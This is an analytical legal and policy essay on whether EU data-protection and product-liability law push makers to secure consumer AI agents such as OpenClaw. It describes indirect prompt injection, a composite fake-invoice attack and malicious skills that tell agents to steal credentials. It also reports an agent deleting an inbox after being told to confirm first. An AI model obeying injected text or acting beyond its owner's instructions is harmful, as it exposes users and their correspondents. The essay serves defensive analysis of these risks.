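# Do laws give developers enough reason to secure consumer AI agents with access to personal data?

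## What consumer AI agents can reach, and why their makers may protect it too little

A consumer AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for a private person by using that person's software, files and accounts. A user might ask it to "clear my inbox" or "pay this week's bills". Such tasks require privileged access, which is permission to read or change data across many programs or accounts, beyond what an ordinary app gets. One flaw can therefore expose or destroy much of what a person keeps on a computer. Data-protection law, product liability, security standards and consumer-protection law might give makers reason to guard against this. Whether that reason is strong enough depends partly on what agents can reach and partly on what makers would do without legal pressure.

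The EU's AI Act does not define "agent", so *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes agents by what they do. An agent splits a goal into smaller tasks, uses outside tools, carries out the intermediate steps without asking about each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan according to the results. For example, an agent can send a reply to a landlord that a chatbot could only draft.

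### Where agents run and what they can touch

Some consumer agents are programs on the user's own computer. Examples are OpenClaw, which is free and open-source, and Claude Cowork, a commercial agent in Anthropic's desktop application. Other agents run in a web browser and act through web pages, so their reach depends on where the user has logged in. An agent can also be part of the operating system, underneath all the apps. These categories already overlap. In July 2026, the OpenClaw Foundation announced that it was working with Microsoft's Windows team on a companion app and "deep platform integration".

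| Form | What it can typically read | What it can typically change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phone app | Its own data, and items the user has allowed, such as photos | Its own data and those items |
| Local agent | The user's files and any service the user connects | Files, programs and settings; it can also send messages |
| Browser agent | Pages it opens, including accounts where the user is logged in | Orders, messages and settings in those accounts |
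| Agent in the operating system | Potentially the screen and the data of many apps | Potentially settings, files and actions in those apps |

The contrast with ordinary apps is sharpest on phones, where an app normally has its own storage area and must ask before it opens the photo library. Desktop software has always been less restricted. An old word processor could technically open most of its owner's files, but its programmers had decided in advance what it would do with them. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) identify this predetermined behavior as what separates conventional programs from agents. An attacker who cannot alter a conventional program's code has to find a bug in it. In an agent, a language model's output decides which command runs next, so an attacker may be able to get in through any text that reaches the model.

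### How a message becomes a command

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which an agent treats text it reads, such as an email or a web page, as an instruction. It works because a language model receives the user's request, the maker's rules and a stranger's email as one long sequence of word fragments, and has no reliable way to tell which of these to follow. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains this weakness in plain terms. Simon Willison, a programmer, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

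He complains that developers often confuse the attack with jailbreaking, where someone persuades a model to break its rules, and then dismiss it as a risk of embarrassing output. In an indirect injection, the user does nothing unusual, and an attacker only has to email someone whose agent reads the mail. Models also vary in their responses, so an instruction that fails once may work on a later attempt.

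By June 2025 Willison had collected examples affecting ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Slack, Anthropic's Claude app and many other products. The makers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which data could leave, but the models could still follow planted text. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) still described prompt injection as a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" of language models, though some makers reported much stronger defences during 2026.

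An injected instruction can do little harm unless the agent has something worth stealing and a way to act. Willison calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read the attacker's text, fetch the data and send it out, but the theft fails if any one of them is missing.

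Meta turned this into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the maker must find another reliable check. Meta gives the example of an imaginary "Email-Bot" that receives a spam message with instructions to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them. The maker could let the bot read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from the real inbox, or require approval before it writes to an unfamiliar address. Any of these would stop the theft, but each would also remove something the owner probably wanted.

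Willison's last condition concerns sending data out, while Meta's also covers changing things. The difference matters a good deal for private users, because an agent with no outside connection beyond its incoming mail could still delete a folder of photos without sending anything to anyone. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not deal with an agent's own mistakes or with users who approve warnings without reading them, and that it fits badly with agents that run in the background, where nobody is around to approve anything.

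### OpenClaw

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 and, after several name changes, gave it its present name in late January 2026. Users connect it to a language model and give it orders through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Signal, but it can also act unprompted. Krebs on Security (2026) observed that it is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026, with full access to the local system and connections to Gmail and the payment service Stripe. When linked to a mailbox and a payment account, it meets every condition on Meta's list.

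OpenClaw's maintainers state openly in their *Security trust model* that the assistant can run any command on the computer, read and write files, use the network and, given access to a chat channel, message anyone. In the standard single-user setup, the assistant runs commands without asking for approval, which the maintainers call "intentional UX", a deliberate choice about the user's experience. They close security reports without action if the reports show only that a prompt injection worked, and not that it got past another control. Their reasoning is defensible. They assume that attackers can manipulate the model, and tell users to configure the system to limit the resulting damage. But that leaves much of the configuration to whoever installed the program.

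Researchers also found many flaws in the rest of the software, and filed 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted these by component, and just over half concerned the gateway (the hub that connects everything else) or the links to chat platforms. Several of those links checked whether a sender was allowed to give the agent orders by using details that the sender could change. Only 11 advisories concerned the text that the model reads. This is weak evidence that injection is rare, because the project does not count injection alone as a vulnerability and so is likely to record few cases of it. The total of 470 also reflects how many people were looking, because OpenClaw had become famous within weeks, before it had a mature process for handling reports.

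One of the flaws, catalogued as CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker who obtained an access token take full control of a victim's OpenClaw and run code on the victim's machine, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026). Other problems came from how people set the program up. *Agentic AI security risks* (2026), the law firm Freshfields' summary of regulators' early warnings, reports that the security company Censys found more than 21,000 installations exposed to the internet, many of them leaking passwords or keys.

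For *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts and the project's own list of reported problems for users' security concerns. They kept the 162 posts and 180 reports that described concrete concerns, and identified in them 521 instances of 59 known types of software weakness, mostly failures of access control, exposed data, injection and unsafe execution. They did not test whether an attacker could exploit each one. They found that untrusted material repeatedly reached parts of the system that treated it as trusted, and they doubt that fixing bugs one at a time will solve this.

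OpenClaw users can also download add-ons called "skills", packages of instructions that teach the agent new tasks, from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026, anyone with an account at least a week old on the code-sharing site GitHub could publish one. *ASTELD* (2026), a study that classifies autonomous agents, reports that the security firm Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, about 12%. A wider scan by Bitdefender found more than 824 among some 10,700, about 8%, and later reports put the total at 1,184. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) traces those 1,184 to only twelve publisher accounts. Some skills tricked the user into installing password-stealing software. Others told the agent to find the credentials and send them off. Scanners that look for malicious code can miss such instructions because they are written in ordinary English.

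An AI agent can cause harm even without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox anyway. She recounted in posts quoted by Krebs on Security that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

The project has since improved its security. Version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, keeps passwords out of the chat history and the model's input, shows where an add-on comes from before the user installs it, and can confine the agent to a chosen workspace. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reported that the security firm Trail of Bits had confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, none critical, and that the project had fixed all the actionable ones. TechSpot noted that sandboxing, which seals a program off from the rest of the computer,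 was still off by default.

OpenClaw's "maker" is now hard to identify. In February 2026 Steinberger announced on his blog, steipete, that he was joining OpenAI to build an agent "that even my mum can use", which would need "a lot more thought on how to do it safely". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's continuing support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). By July the foundation was running as an American non-profit. OpenAI is a major donor and has set up an internal team, Claw Labs, led by Steinberger, to work on shared improvements to the product. According to OpenClaw, he also still makes its technical decisions. The non-profit therefore gives the software away, but the person with the most say over its defaults works for one of the largest AI companies.

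### One email, three losses

Suppose a woman uses an agent to read her mail, organise her photos and pay household bills. An attacker emails her a fake electrician's invoice that contains instructions for the agent. When she asks the agent to deal with the day's mail, it mistakes the attacker's instructions for hers. It sends her entire mail archive to a stranger, deletes her photos and pays the invoice. The attacker did not need her password because she had already given the agent permission for every kind of action it took.

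The example is a composite, but its parts are realistic. A similar deletion happened in Yue's case, though without an attacker. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated how an injection could make Claude Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker's account. Willison records this episode and many similar ones in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. Nannini and colleagues list reading invoices and triggering payment among the ordinary jobs of business agents.

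The three losses differ in ways that will affect any legal remedy. The payment is a definite sum and appears on a bank statement. The photos may have no market value, and she can recover them only if there is a backup. She may never learn that the archive has leaked, and she cannot undo the leak, which exposes both her and everyone who ever wrote to her.

The safeguards differ too. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests, targets the kind of leak in the example. Blocking outgoing data would not save the photos. A prompt before each payment might let her catch the invoice if she checks it carefully, but the attacker has designed the invoice to look like a bill she owes.

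### Why a maker may spend too little

Hardening means changing an agent's design, defaults or permissions so that it is harder to misuse, or so that misuse does less damage. The maker initially pays for this, while the user benefits. Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard costs $2 per user per year and halves a 1% yearly chance of losing $1,000. It saves the average user $5 a year, so it is worth having. But if the maker bears only a tenth of users' losses, the safeguard saves the maker just 50 cents per user, and a maker that considers only its own finances will leave it out. The maker has even less financial reason to protect the people whose letters are in the leaked archive, since they never chose the product.

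Users could close the gap by paying extra for a safer agent if they could recognise one, but mostly they can't. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher, told Fortune (2026) that average users are unlikely to fully understand OpenClaw's security problems. Buyers can see at once whether an agent books the right train, but not whether it checks permissions properly halfway through a task. Economists have described the same problem in the used-car market, where buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will not pay more for good ones, so sellers have less reason to supply them.

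Hardening can also make the product less useful, which may matter more to a maker than the cost of the engineering. Shea-Blymyer called this the basic tension in such systems: the more permissions an agent has, the more appealing it is to use and "also the more dangerous". OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said that Lockdown Mode was "not meant for everyone" because it removes some functionality. Willison concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief. Approval prompts interrupt users, who soon click through them by habit, so they make the agent less convenient and may add little safety. If a company restricts its agent and its rivals do not, its product may look inferior.

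Makers also have reasons to protect these agents. They care about their reputations, which is presumably one reason they fixed the leaks on Willison's list so fast, and OpenClaw went through an outside audit. Business customers can also ask for more security than households can. Microsoft built Scout, an agent for companies, on OpenClaw's technology and advertises "enterprise-grade security and controls". OpenAI says it runs persistent agents of this type with sandboxing, automatic review and monitoring. Consumers who download OpenClaw, by contrast, get it with the sandbox switched off. This difference fits the idea that makers provide security where the buyer can judge it or the operator bears the loss, though companies, unlike households, also have staff to configure it. It doesn't prove that makers spend too little, which would require figures for what hardening costs and how much loss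 it prevents.

If makers do underspend on security, the law can act before sale or after harm. A rule that applies before sale requires particular safeguards, whether or not anyone has been harmed. In the invented example, it requires the $2 safeguard. Such a rule can protect people who would never discover a leak, but someone has to know in advance that the safeguard is the right one and then check that the maker has included it. Liability after harm lets the maker, who usually knows the product best, choose the safeguard, and makes it liable for the harm that follows. This works only to the extent that victims claim successfully. If one victim in ten notices the loss, traces it to the agent and recovers the money, the maker again pays a tenth of the damage and again leaves the safeguard out.

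Inspection and liability are both hard to apply to an agent like OpenClaw. Researchers filed 150 of the 470 advisories in the last twelve days of February 2026, while the project was still fixing problems from the previous batch. A certificate an inspector issued in mid-February would soon have described out-of-date software. A non-profit that gives its product away may also have little money to compensate users for lost photos.

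## The case that data-protection law is enough

Defenders of data-protection law can reply that Europe already has a rule against saving $2 on a safeguard by leaving users less protected. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) has applied since May 2018 to most organisations that handle information about identifiable people in the EU. Its text never mentions AI agents, but on this view it covers them anyway. Under Recital 15, protection should not depend on the techniques used (recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law). The definition of "processing" covers nearly everything an agent does with a mailbox, including retrieving, consulting, sending and deleting. A "personal data breach" is a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, which includes both a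 leaked mail archive and a wiped photo collection.

The duties fall on controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. The regulators' case is strong once a company holds one of these roles, but with consumer agents, much of the difficulty is establishing that any company does.

### What controllers and processors owe

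| Article | Who owes it | Duty | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(f) | Controller | Keep personal data secure, as a basic principle | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover |
| 25 | Controller | Build protection into the design and the defaults | €10 million or 2% |
| 32 | Controller and processor | Provide security appropriate to the risk | €10 million or 2% |
| 33 | Controller (a processor must alert its controller) | Report a breach to the regulator, within 72 hours where feasible | €10 million or 2% |
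| 82 | Controller and, more narrowly, processor | Compensate people harmed by an infringement | No fine; courts award damages |

Article 32 is the main security provision. In choosing their measures, companies must consider the state of the art (a phrase with no settled meaning for agents), the cost, and how likely and severe the harm to people would be. The examples in the European Union's text include encryption, regular testing and the ability to restore data after an incident. The relevant risk is to the people whose data is processed, so a controller that left out the $2 safeguard would struggle to call its security appropriate. An economist would weigh cost against harm in roughly the same way, but under Article 32 nobody supplies the figures, and a regulator or judge usually makes the comparison afterwards.

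Article 25 applies earlier, when the controller is still choosing how the product will work. By default, the product may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit covers how much data is collected, how long it is stored and who can access it. An agent that can read fifteen years of email when it needs only today's is hard to reconcile with that limit.

A victim may never hear of a leak unless the controller discloses it. Article 33 of the GDPR requires the controller to tell the regulator about a breach, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the people affected is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell them too.

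Article 83 of the GDPR lets the European Union's national regulators fine a company up to a fixed sum or a percentage of its annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the higher of its two ceilings, €20 million or 4%, a company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €40 million, and a start-up that takes in €3 million a year could be fined up to €20 million, more than it could pay. If a single careless default setting infringes Articles 5, 25 and 32 together, the total fine may not exceed the ceiling for the gravest infringement. Regulators must consider the number of people affected, the damage they suffered, any negligence and the security measures already in place. They may also count "losses avoided" through the infringement, which would include money a maker saved by skipping a safeguard. A company that ignores an order to limit or stop its processing also faces the higher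 ceiling, and the order itself could harm a young product more than a fine. These amounts are maximums and don't show how often regulators impose fines.

### Why autonomy is no excuse

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of a report on agentic AI by the ICO, the British data-protection regulator, sets out who is responsible for the data that agents handle. In the ICO's view, agents are not legal entities, and organisations stay responsible for the data even if they try to blame the software. A maker might object that nobody can be responsible for what an unpredictable agent does, and the ICO concedes that developers and deployers lack full control over it. But there is a good answer to this objection, because they still decide whether to release the agent and how much risk to tolerate, and they can give it less access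 if they cannot predict what it will do.

The ICO also wants organisations to have a justifiable reason for each kind of data an agent can reach, and does not accept possible later use as a reason. It compares this to least privilege, the rule that software gets only the access its present task needs. The people it consulted disagreed about how far to take this. Some wanted users to choose an agent's access at first and perhaps widen it once the agent had proved reliable. Others preferred to give the agent a lot of information from the start, because context makes it more useful. The ICO left the technical question open, so British developers know they must limit an agent's access but not how tightly.

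The ICO says members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to set up a consumer agent's safeguards or keep them current, so suppliers should put good governance in place before the sale and make sure the system suits the customer. It doesn't cite an article of the law for this. Article 25 of the GDPR would support it if the supplier is a controller, but it is hard to find an article that would if the supplier is neither a controller nor a processor.

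In February 2026, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, published more detailed guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. It treats an agent as a means of processing data that a controller has chosen, so the controller answers for the result. If the controller buys the whole agent as a service, the supplier becomes its processor, and so does the provider of an outside language model that receives personal data. If the controller runs the agent entirely on its own machines, no other party shares the responsibility. The AEPD also foresees an agent accepting terms or giving consent in a user's name, which could bring in companies the user has never heard of. It lists shifting all responsibility onto the user or a human supervisor as a threat.

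The guidance also deals at length with memory, where an agent stores information from one task to use in another. The AEPD gives the example of a customer-service agent that remembers past complaints. If its memory isn't divided, a customer could plant instructions that make the agent reveal details about someone else. The agency recommends separate compartments, strict deletion dates, cleaning of stored text and a way to switch storage off. This advice would be important for an agent that reads email, because its memory might preserve the contents of messages the owner deleted long ago.

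The AEPD also adopts Meta's rule of two, which it traces to a 2021 browser-security rule. Like Meta, it uses an email agent as its example. An agent that automatically answers unvetted mail and has free access to sensitive information has all three risky properties, and the AEPD concludes that this configuration "should not be allowed". The agency regards the rule as a bare minimum, to which data-protection law adds requirements such as accuracy and minimisation.

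This is close to a regulator's verdict on the agent that leaked the archive. Guidance does not bind courts, and regulators elsewhere may disagree with it. Even so, a controller that released a mail agent with all three properties would have to explain to the Spanish authority, the AEPD, why it had ignored a published minimum. The AEPD also recommends measures relevant to the photos and the payment: planning how to reverse an agent's actions, running agents in a sandbox and requiring human approval for tools that could do serious harm.

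The AEPD's advice is for organisations, however, and expressly excludes domestic use of agents, though it notes that the law may impose requirements there too. Its most useful advice about mail agents is therefore not written for a woman who uses one to pay her household bills.

### What the Irish regulator obtained, and what Spain recorded

The best evidence that data-protection law can change consumer agents is a statement that Ireland's Data Protection Commission issued on 4 December 2026. The Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. According to *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), several of these companies had planned to train AI models on private messages obtained through agents or similar tools, but committed not to after discussions with the regulator over the preceding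 weeks. The regulator had told them that such training would violate the GDPR and seriously intrude on both users and the people who write to them, most of whom would not know that an agent was involved. It also secured commitments from several companies about sensitive data, such as health records, and talks on that subject continue.

The regulator got this result quickly, without announcing a fine, and it protects correspondents who never chose the product. But the Data Protection Commission describes its statement as specific to training data. In it, the regulator does not ask any company to defend an agent against a malicious email, limit what the agent can delete or check payments. Nor does it name the companies, so users cannot tell whether the agent connected to their mail is covered. Makers may also resist securing their agents more than they resist giving up training on private mail,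 because security often removes a feature, while a company can stop the training without removing anything the customer sees.

The same regulator prefers to raise problems before a product launches. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss products with the regulator while the design can still change. This is an answer to the complaint that data-protection law takes effect only after harm is done. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, adds that the regulator says its work has significantly improved compliance and that it expects more cases involving agents. A company with headquarters in Dublin has reason to take part because it will deal with the regulator again, but an American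 foundation that gives away code has much less reason to volunteer. The chapter of observations on AI in the regulator's report has headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for security, which suggests that most of the discussions have been about other subjects.

In September 2026 the Spanish data-protection authority (AEPD) announced a breach in which an attacker had used an AI agent against an organisation. The AEPD's blog post of 14 September, *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, explains that the agent looked for weaknesses in generic files, logged in successfully and searched the application until it found a flaw. It could then modify personal data and open invoices. Because the agent was the attacker's tool, the breach is not direct evidence about assistants leaking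 data, though a reader could easily misread headlines such as *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026) that way.

The AEPD cautioned that the facts come from the victim's own notification, which it had yet to analyse, and that the use of a well-known language model does not mean that anyone had compromised the model or its provider. One case also does not show a trend, and the AEPD's *Informe brechas junio 2026* (2026) counts 4,494 breach notifications in the twelve months to June, some of them updates to earlier ones. The agency's lessons were for organisations that hold data. *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AEPD wants them to include AI-driven attacks in their risk analyses and to check whether their response procedures are fast enough.

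The notification shows that attackers have begun to use agents in real breaches, and that the reporting duty can reveal such cases. It is not evidence of how well makers protect consumer agents. A lack of notifications about consumer agents would not show that they are secure either, because if an agent on a woman's own laptop sent her mail to a stranger, there might be no organisation with a duty to report it.

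### Where the agent runs decides who is responsible

The GDPR can leave both the user and the maker of a consumer AI agent without data-protection duties. Article 2 exempts a person's purely personal or household use of data, and recital 18 gives correspondence and address books as examples. Someone who runs an agent only for such purposes therefore has no duties under the GDPR. The agent's maker has them only if it is also a controller or a processor. Otherwise, recital 78 provides only that producers of software that processes personal data "should be encouraged" to consider data protection when they design their products.

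The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, even for free. How it applies to an agent's maker depends on the maker's role, and that role depends largely on where the agent runs.

When an agent runs on its developer's servers, the developer chooses the model, where copies of the mail are stored, how long logs are kept and which actions need approval. That makes it look like a controller. It could argue that it merely follows the woman's instructions and is therefore her processor. This would do little to reduce its security duties, because Article 32 binds processors too, and recital 18 confirms that the European Union's rules apply to controllers and processors that provide the means for household activities. The developer would gain more by avoiding Article 25, which binds only controllers, and by having to report a breach only to its controller. That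 would be the woman, and the household exemption spares her from telling the regulator. The argument is not very convincing, since a customer who ticks a few boxes does not decide how a company stores and protects her mail. Under Article 28, a processor that starts to determine the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller.

Some agents run on the user's computer but call their developer's model, which is roughly how Claude Cowork works. The program on the computer sends text to the model, which returns the next command. Any letter the model reads passes through the developer's servers, where the developer has much the same duties as with a hosted agent. But if the model returns a command to send the archive to an attacker, the program can upload the file directly from the laptop, without most of the archive ever passing through the developer's systems.

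It is much less clear whether the developer is also a controller for what happens on the laptop. The EU's Court of Justice held in two 2018 cases, one on Facebook fan pages and the other on door-to-door preaching by Jehovah's Witnesses, that a joint controller need not have access to the data. The developer's model also chooses each command, which gives the developer far more influence over what the agent does than the maker of a word processor has over its customers' letters. But the woman chose the task and the files, and recital 78 would make little sense if every producer were a controller. Regulators who believe that existing law is enough need the developer to count as a controller, at least for agents whose model the developer runs.

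Data-protection law is harder to apply when a user connects OpenClaw to another company's model. The model's provider is responsible for the text it receives, but the OpenClaw project chose the default settings and receives none of the user's email.

**A local open-source agent at home.** Suppose the woman instead runs OpenClaw with a model on her own computer. No company receives her data through the agent. The project published the code, but it does not decide what happens to her letters and never handles them, so on the ordinary reading it is neither controller nor processor. Recital 18 does not change this, because it applies only to providers that already hold one of those roles. Nobody therefore has a duty to her to secure the agent itself. Her mail service and her bank remain controllers, but only of their own systems, where they see a customer who has logged in properly.

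The exemption has limits. In a 2014 case about a Czech homeowner's security camera, the Court of Justice held that filming the public street was not a purely household activity. If the woman also runs a small business from her mailbox, her customers' data will probably fall outside the exemption. She then becomes a controller and must secure the agent under Article 32, which is rather perverse, because the people who chose its defaults still have no such duty.

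Defenders can argue that the law puts indirect pressure on developers. Article 28 allows controllers to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security, so companies have a legal reason to demand safer agents from their suppliers. Households may benefit too if their agents use the same code. This might work in time, but the contrast between Microsoft's Scout and the free version of OpenClaw suggests that so far business customers have received most of the benefit.

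### Compensation after a leak

Where the GDPR does apply, Article 82 gives anyone who suffers material or non-material damage from an infringement a right to compensation, which they can claim without waiting for a regulator to act. A controller is liable for the damage its unlawful processing causes. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the law places on processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. Either avoids liability if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

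The leading ruling on hacked data helps victims a good deal. In 2019 hackers broke into Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published data about more than six million people. One of them sought about €510 in compensation because she feared her data would be misused. In case C-340/21, decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice held that such fear can itself be non-material damage if the national court finds it well founded. The Court also held that a successful attack does not by itself show that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate and does not escape liability merely because criminals caused the leak.

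The burden of proof may matter more to a victim of an agent than the point about fear. She cannot inspect the developer's servers or find out why the model followed instructions in an electrician's invoice. The developer would have to show that its safeguards were appropriate even though the injection worked. It could argue that nobody can stop every injection. A court could then ask why the developer had let one agent read mail from strangers, open the whole archive and send messages without approval. The AEPD's guidance would help the claimant with that question.

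The sums are usually small, however. The Court of Justice treats damages under the GDPR as compensation, not punishment, and it held in January 2024 that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse does not entitle a person to damages. In a November 2024 case about Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for the mere loss of control over data, a sum that few people will go to court alone to recover.

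California has dealt with this problem by setting damages in advance. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, if inadequate security lets someone steal certain kinds of data, each affected resident can claim between $107 and $799 per incident without proving any loss, or their actual loss if it is larger. The range was $100 to $750 until an inflation adjustment in January 2025. If a developer's carelessness exposed the data of 100,000 Californians, the statutory damages would come to between $10.7 million and $79.9 million, enough for a class-action lawyer to take the case.

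The Californian right is also much narrower than the right under the GDPR, which covers any information about an identifiable person. It covers unencrypted data of listed types, such as a name together with a social security number, medical information, or a bank account number and its access code. It also covers an email address with its password. A mail archive built up over many years probably contains something on the list, but the list doesn't include a friend's confession of an affair. The defendant must be a for-profit business of a certain size or type that determines the purposes and means of the processing. Californian law therefore raises the same difficulty over roles as European law, and it also exempts non-profits. A foundation like OpenClaw's would seem to fall outside the law on both counts.

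### The three losses under this law

Legislators wrote these rules for harms like the leaked archive. If the agent ran on its developer's servers, the developer had to secure the mail, must report the leak once it knows of it, and may owe compensation to the woman and to everyone whose letters were inside. The weak point is that the developer may not know, because a message sent on an injected command can look like any other that the agent sends for its owner. A developer that monitors its agents closely will have more leaks to report than one that keeps few records, which may never learn of any. The duty to test and the AEPD's advice to keep actions traceable both discourage developers from keeping few records, but a regulator would have to notice the missing records before it could act.

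The loss of the photos would fit the law's definition of a breach, which covers destruction and loss even when no outsider sees the data. Spanish organisations do report such breaches. In the AEPD's figures for June 2026, 108 notifications involved availability, meaning data that people could no longer reach, compared with 418 that involved confidentiality. A developer that hosts its agent also has to be able to restore data after an incident, so it would need a good explanation for an agent that can permanently delete a photo library. The woman would find it harder to get damages. She could not claim fear of misuse, since nobody has the pictures, and she would have to persuade a court to put a figure on her distress. California's fixed sums would not help her, because they require theft or disclosure.

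The false invoice is the most awkward of the three cases. Recitals 75 and 85 of the GDPR mention fraud and financial loss among the harms that careless processing can cause, and Article 82 covers lost money, but the woman's loss must result from an infringement of the regulation. The developer could reply that the agent was deceived about a debt, as a person might have been, and that no failure of data security occurred. Her best answer is that the agent used her account details on a stranger's instructions, and that Article 5(1)(f) requires protection against unauthorised processing. A court might accept this. She may also have a separate claim against her bank under payment law.

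If she runs an open-source agent wholly on her own computer, she loses even the strong claim over the archive. Her correspondents are in the same position, although they never agreed to let an agent read their letters. They have no claim under the GDPR against the project, which is not a controller, or against her, because the household exemption covers her, so the thief is the only party left to pursue.

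## The case for making developers liable for the damage

Data-protection law binds whoever handles personal data, so it may not cover the maker of an agent that runs on its owner's laptop. Product liability makes a product's maker pay for the damage its defects cause, wherever the product runs. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove that the maker was careless. From 9 December 2026, every EU country must apply strict liability to software, including AI agents.

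### Why the bill should go to the developer

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In the case of the false invoice, that is almost certainly the developer, who can protect every user by changing one default. The woman could protect herself only by reading every email before her agent did, which would leave her with little use for an agent. Her bank sees an ordinary payment, and the police will probably never find the attacker.

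Liability can give developers reason to add a safeguard even if they pay for only part of the damage. In the earlier illustration, a $2 safeguard prevents $5 of expected losses per user, so a developer that bears more than 40% of those losses saves money by adding it. Much therefore depends on what share of the losses developers pay.

Strict liability also gives makers a reason to look for safeguards that nobody else has thought of. Suppose the $2 safeguard is in place and $5 of expected losses per user remain. The maker's engineers realise that holding unusual payments for a day would cost another $1 per user and prevent $3 of those losses. A maker liable only for carelessness could skip the idea, since a court might never hear of it. A strictly liable maker would have to pay for those losses, so adding the hold saves it $2 per user. This is the best argument for liability in a field where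 attackers change their methods from month to month, because the maker pays for the damage from a new flaw whether or not a regulator foresaw it.

### Software becomes a product

Under the old European rules from 1985, lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles the dispute by defining software as a product, whether it is installed on a laptop or runs in the cloud. The developer counts as the manufacturer, and so does a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand. Where the agent runs matters far less under this directive than under the GDPR.

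The directive does not cover information, such as the content of an e-book. Some of OpenClaw's downloadable skills consist of instructions in plain English, so it could be unclear whether the directive covers them. A court could classify such a file as software, because it controls what a machine does, or as information, because a person could read it as a manual.

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court asks what the public is entitled to expect, and considers the product's presentation, foreseeable uses and ability to learn, as well as the other products people will connect to it. A cybersecurity weakness can be enough to make a product defective. Releasing a better version does not by itself show that the old one was defective.

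A court would have to decide how much safety the public may expect from an agent that reads mail. A developer could argue that prompt injection is well known and that no sensible person expects an agent to be immune to it. The woman could reasonably reply that people may expect a mail assistant not to send fifteen years of letters to a stranger without checking. She would not have to show that the model should have detected the trick. Meta's rule of two would help her show that other designs were available. No court has yet decided such a case under the new rules, and judges in different countries may well disagree.

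The directive removes several of the excuses a developer would naturally reach for:

| What a developer might argue | What the directive provides |
|---|---|
| A criminal caused the damage | A third party's act does not reduce the maker's liability if the product was also defective (Article 13) |
| The documentation warned users | A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe (recital 31) |
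| Nobody could predict what the model would do | A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm (recital 32) |
| The flaw appeared after release | This is no defence if the flaw lies in software, or a missing security update, that is still within the maker's control (Article 11) |
| The user accepted terms excluding liability | Such terms cannot limit the victim's claim (Article 15) |

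The rule on third parties matters most for the running example, because all three losses begin with a criminal's email. The rule on warnings matters for projects like OpenClaw, whose maintainers are frank about what their software can do. If the directive applied to them, those warnings would not be a defence. A developer can still argue that the state of knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but that argument is harder to make about an attack as well known as this one.

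For up to ten years after a product reaches the market, the directive makes its developer liable for damage that results when a missing security update leaves the product defective. It doesn't require anyone to issue updates. If the developer supplied the update and the user carelessly failed to install it, a court may reduce or refuse her compensation. Researchers reported flaws in OpenClaw so often that a household that updated it only once a month would nearly always have had an out-of-date version. A developer that installs updates automatically protects the user and avoids a dispute over who was at fault.

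The developer will similarly argue that the woman contributed to her own loss if she approved the payment out of habit, without reading the prompt. But foreseeable use includes some misuse, and the European Parliament and Council of the European Union give the example of a machine operator whose concentration lapses. A developer can foresee that users shown forty approval prompts a day will stop reading them.

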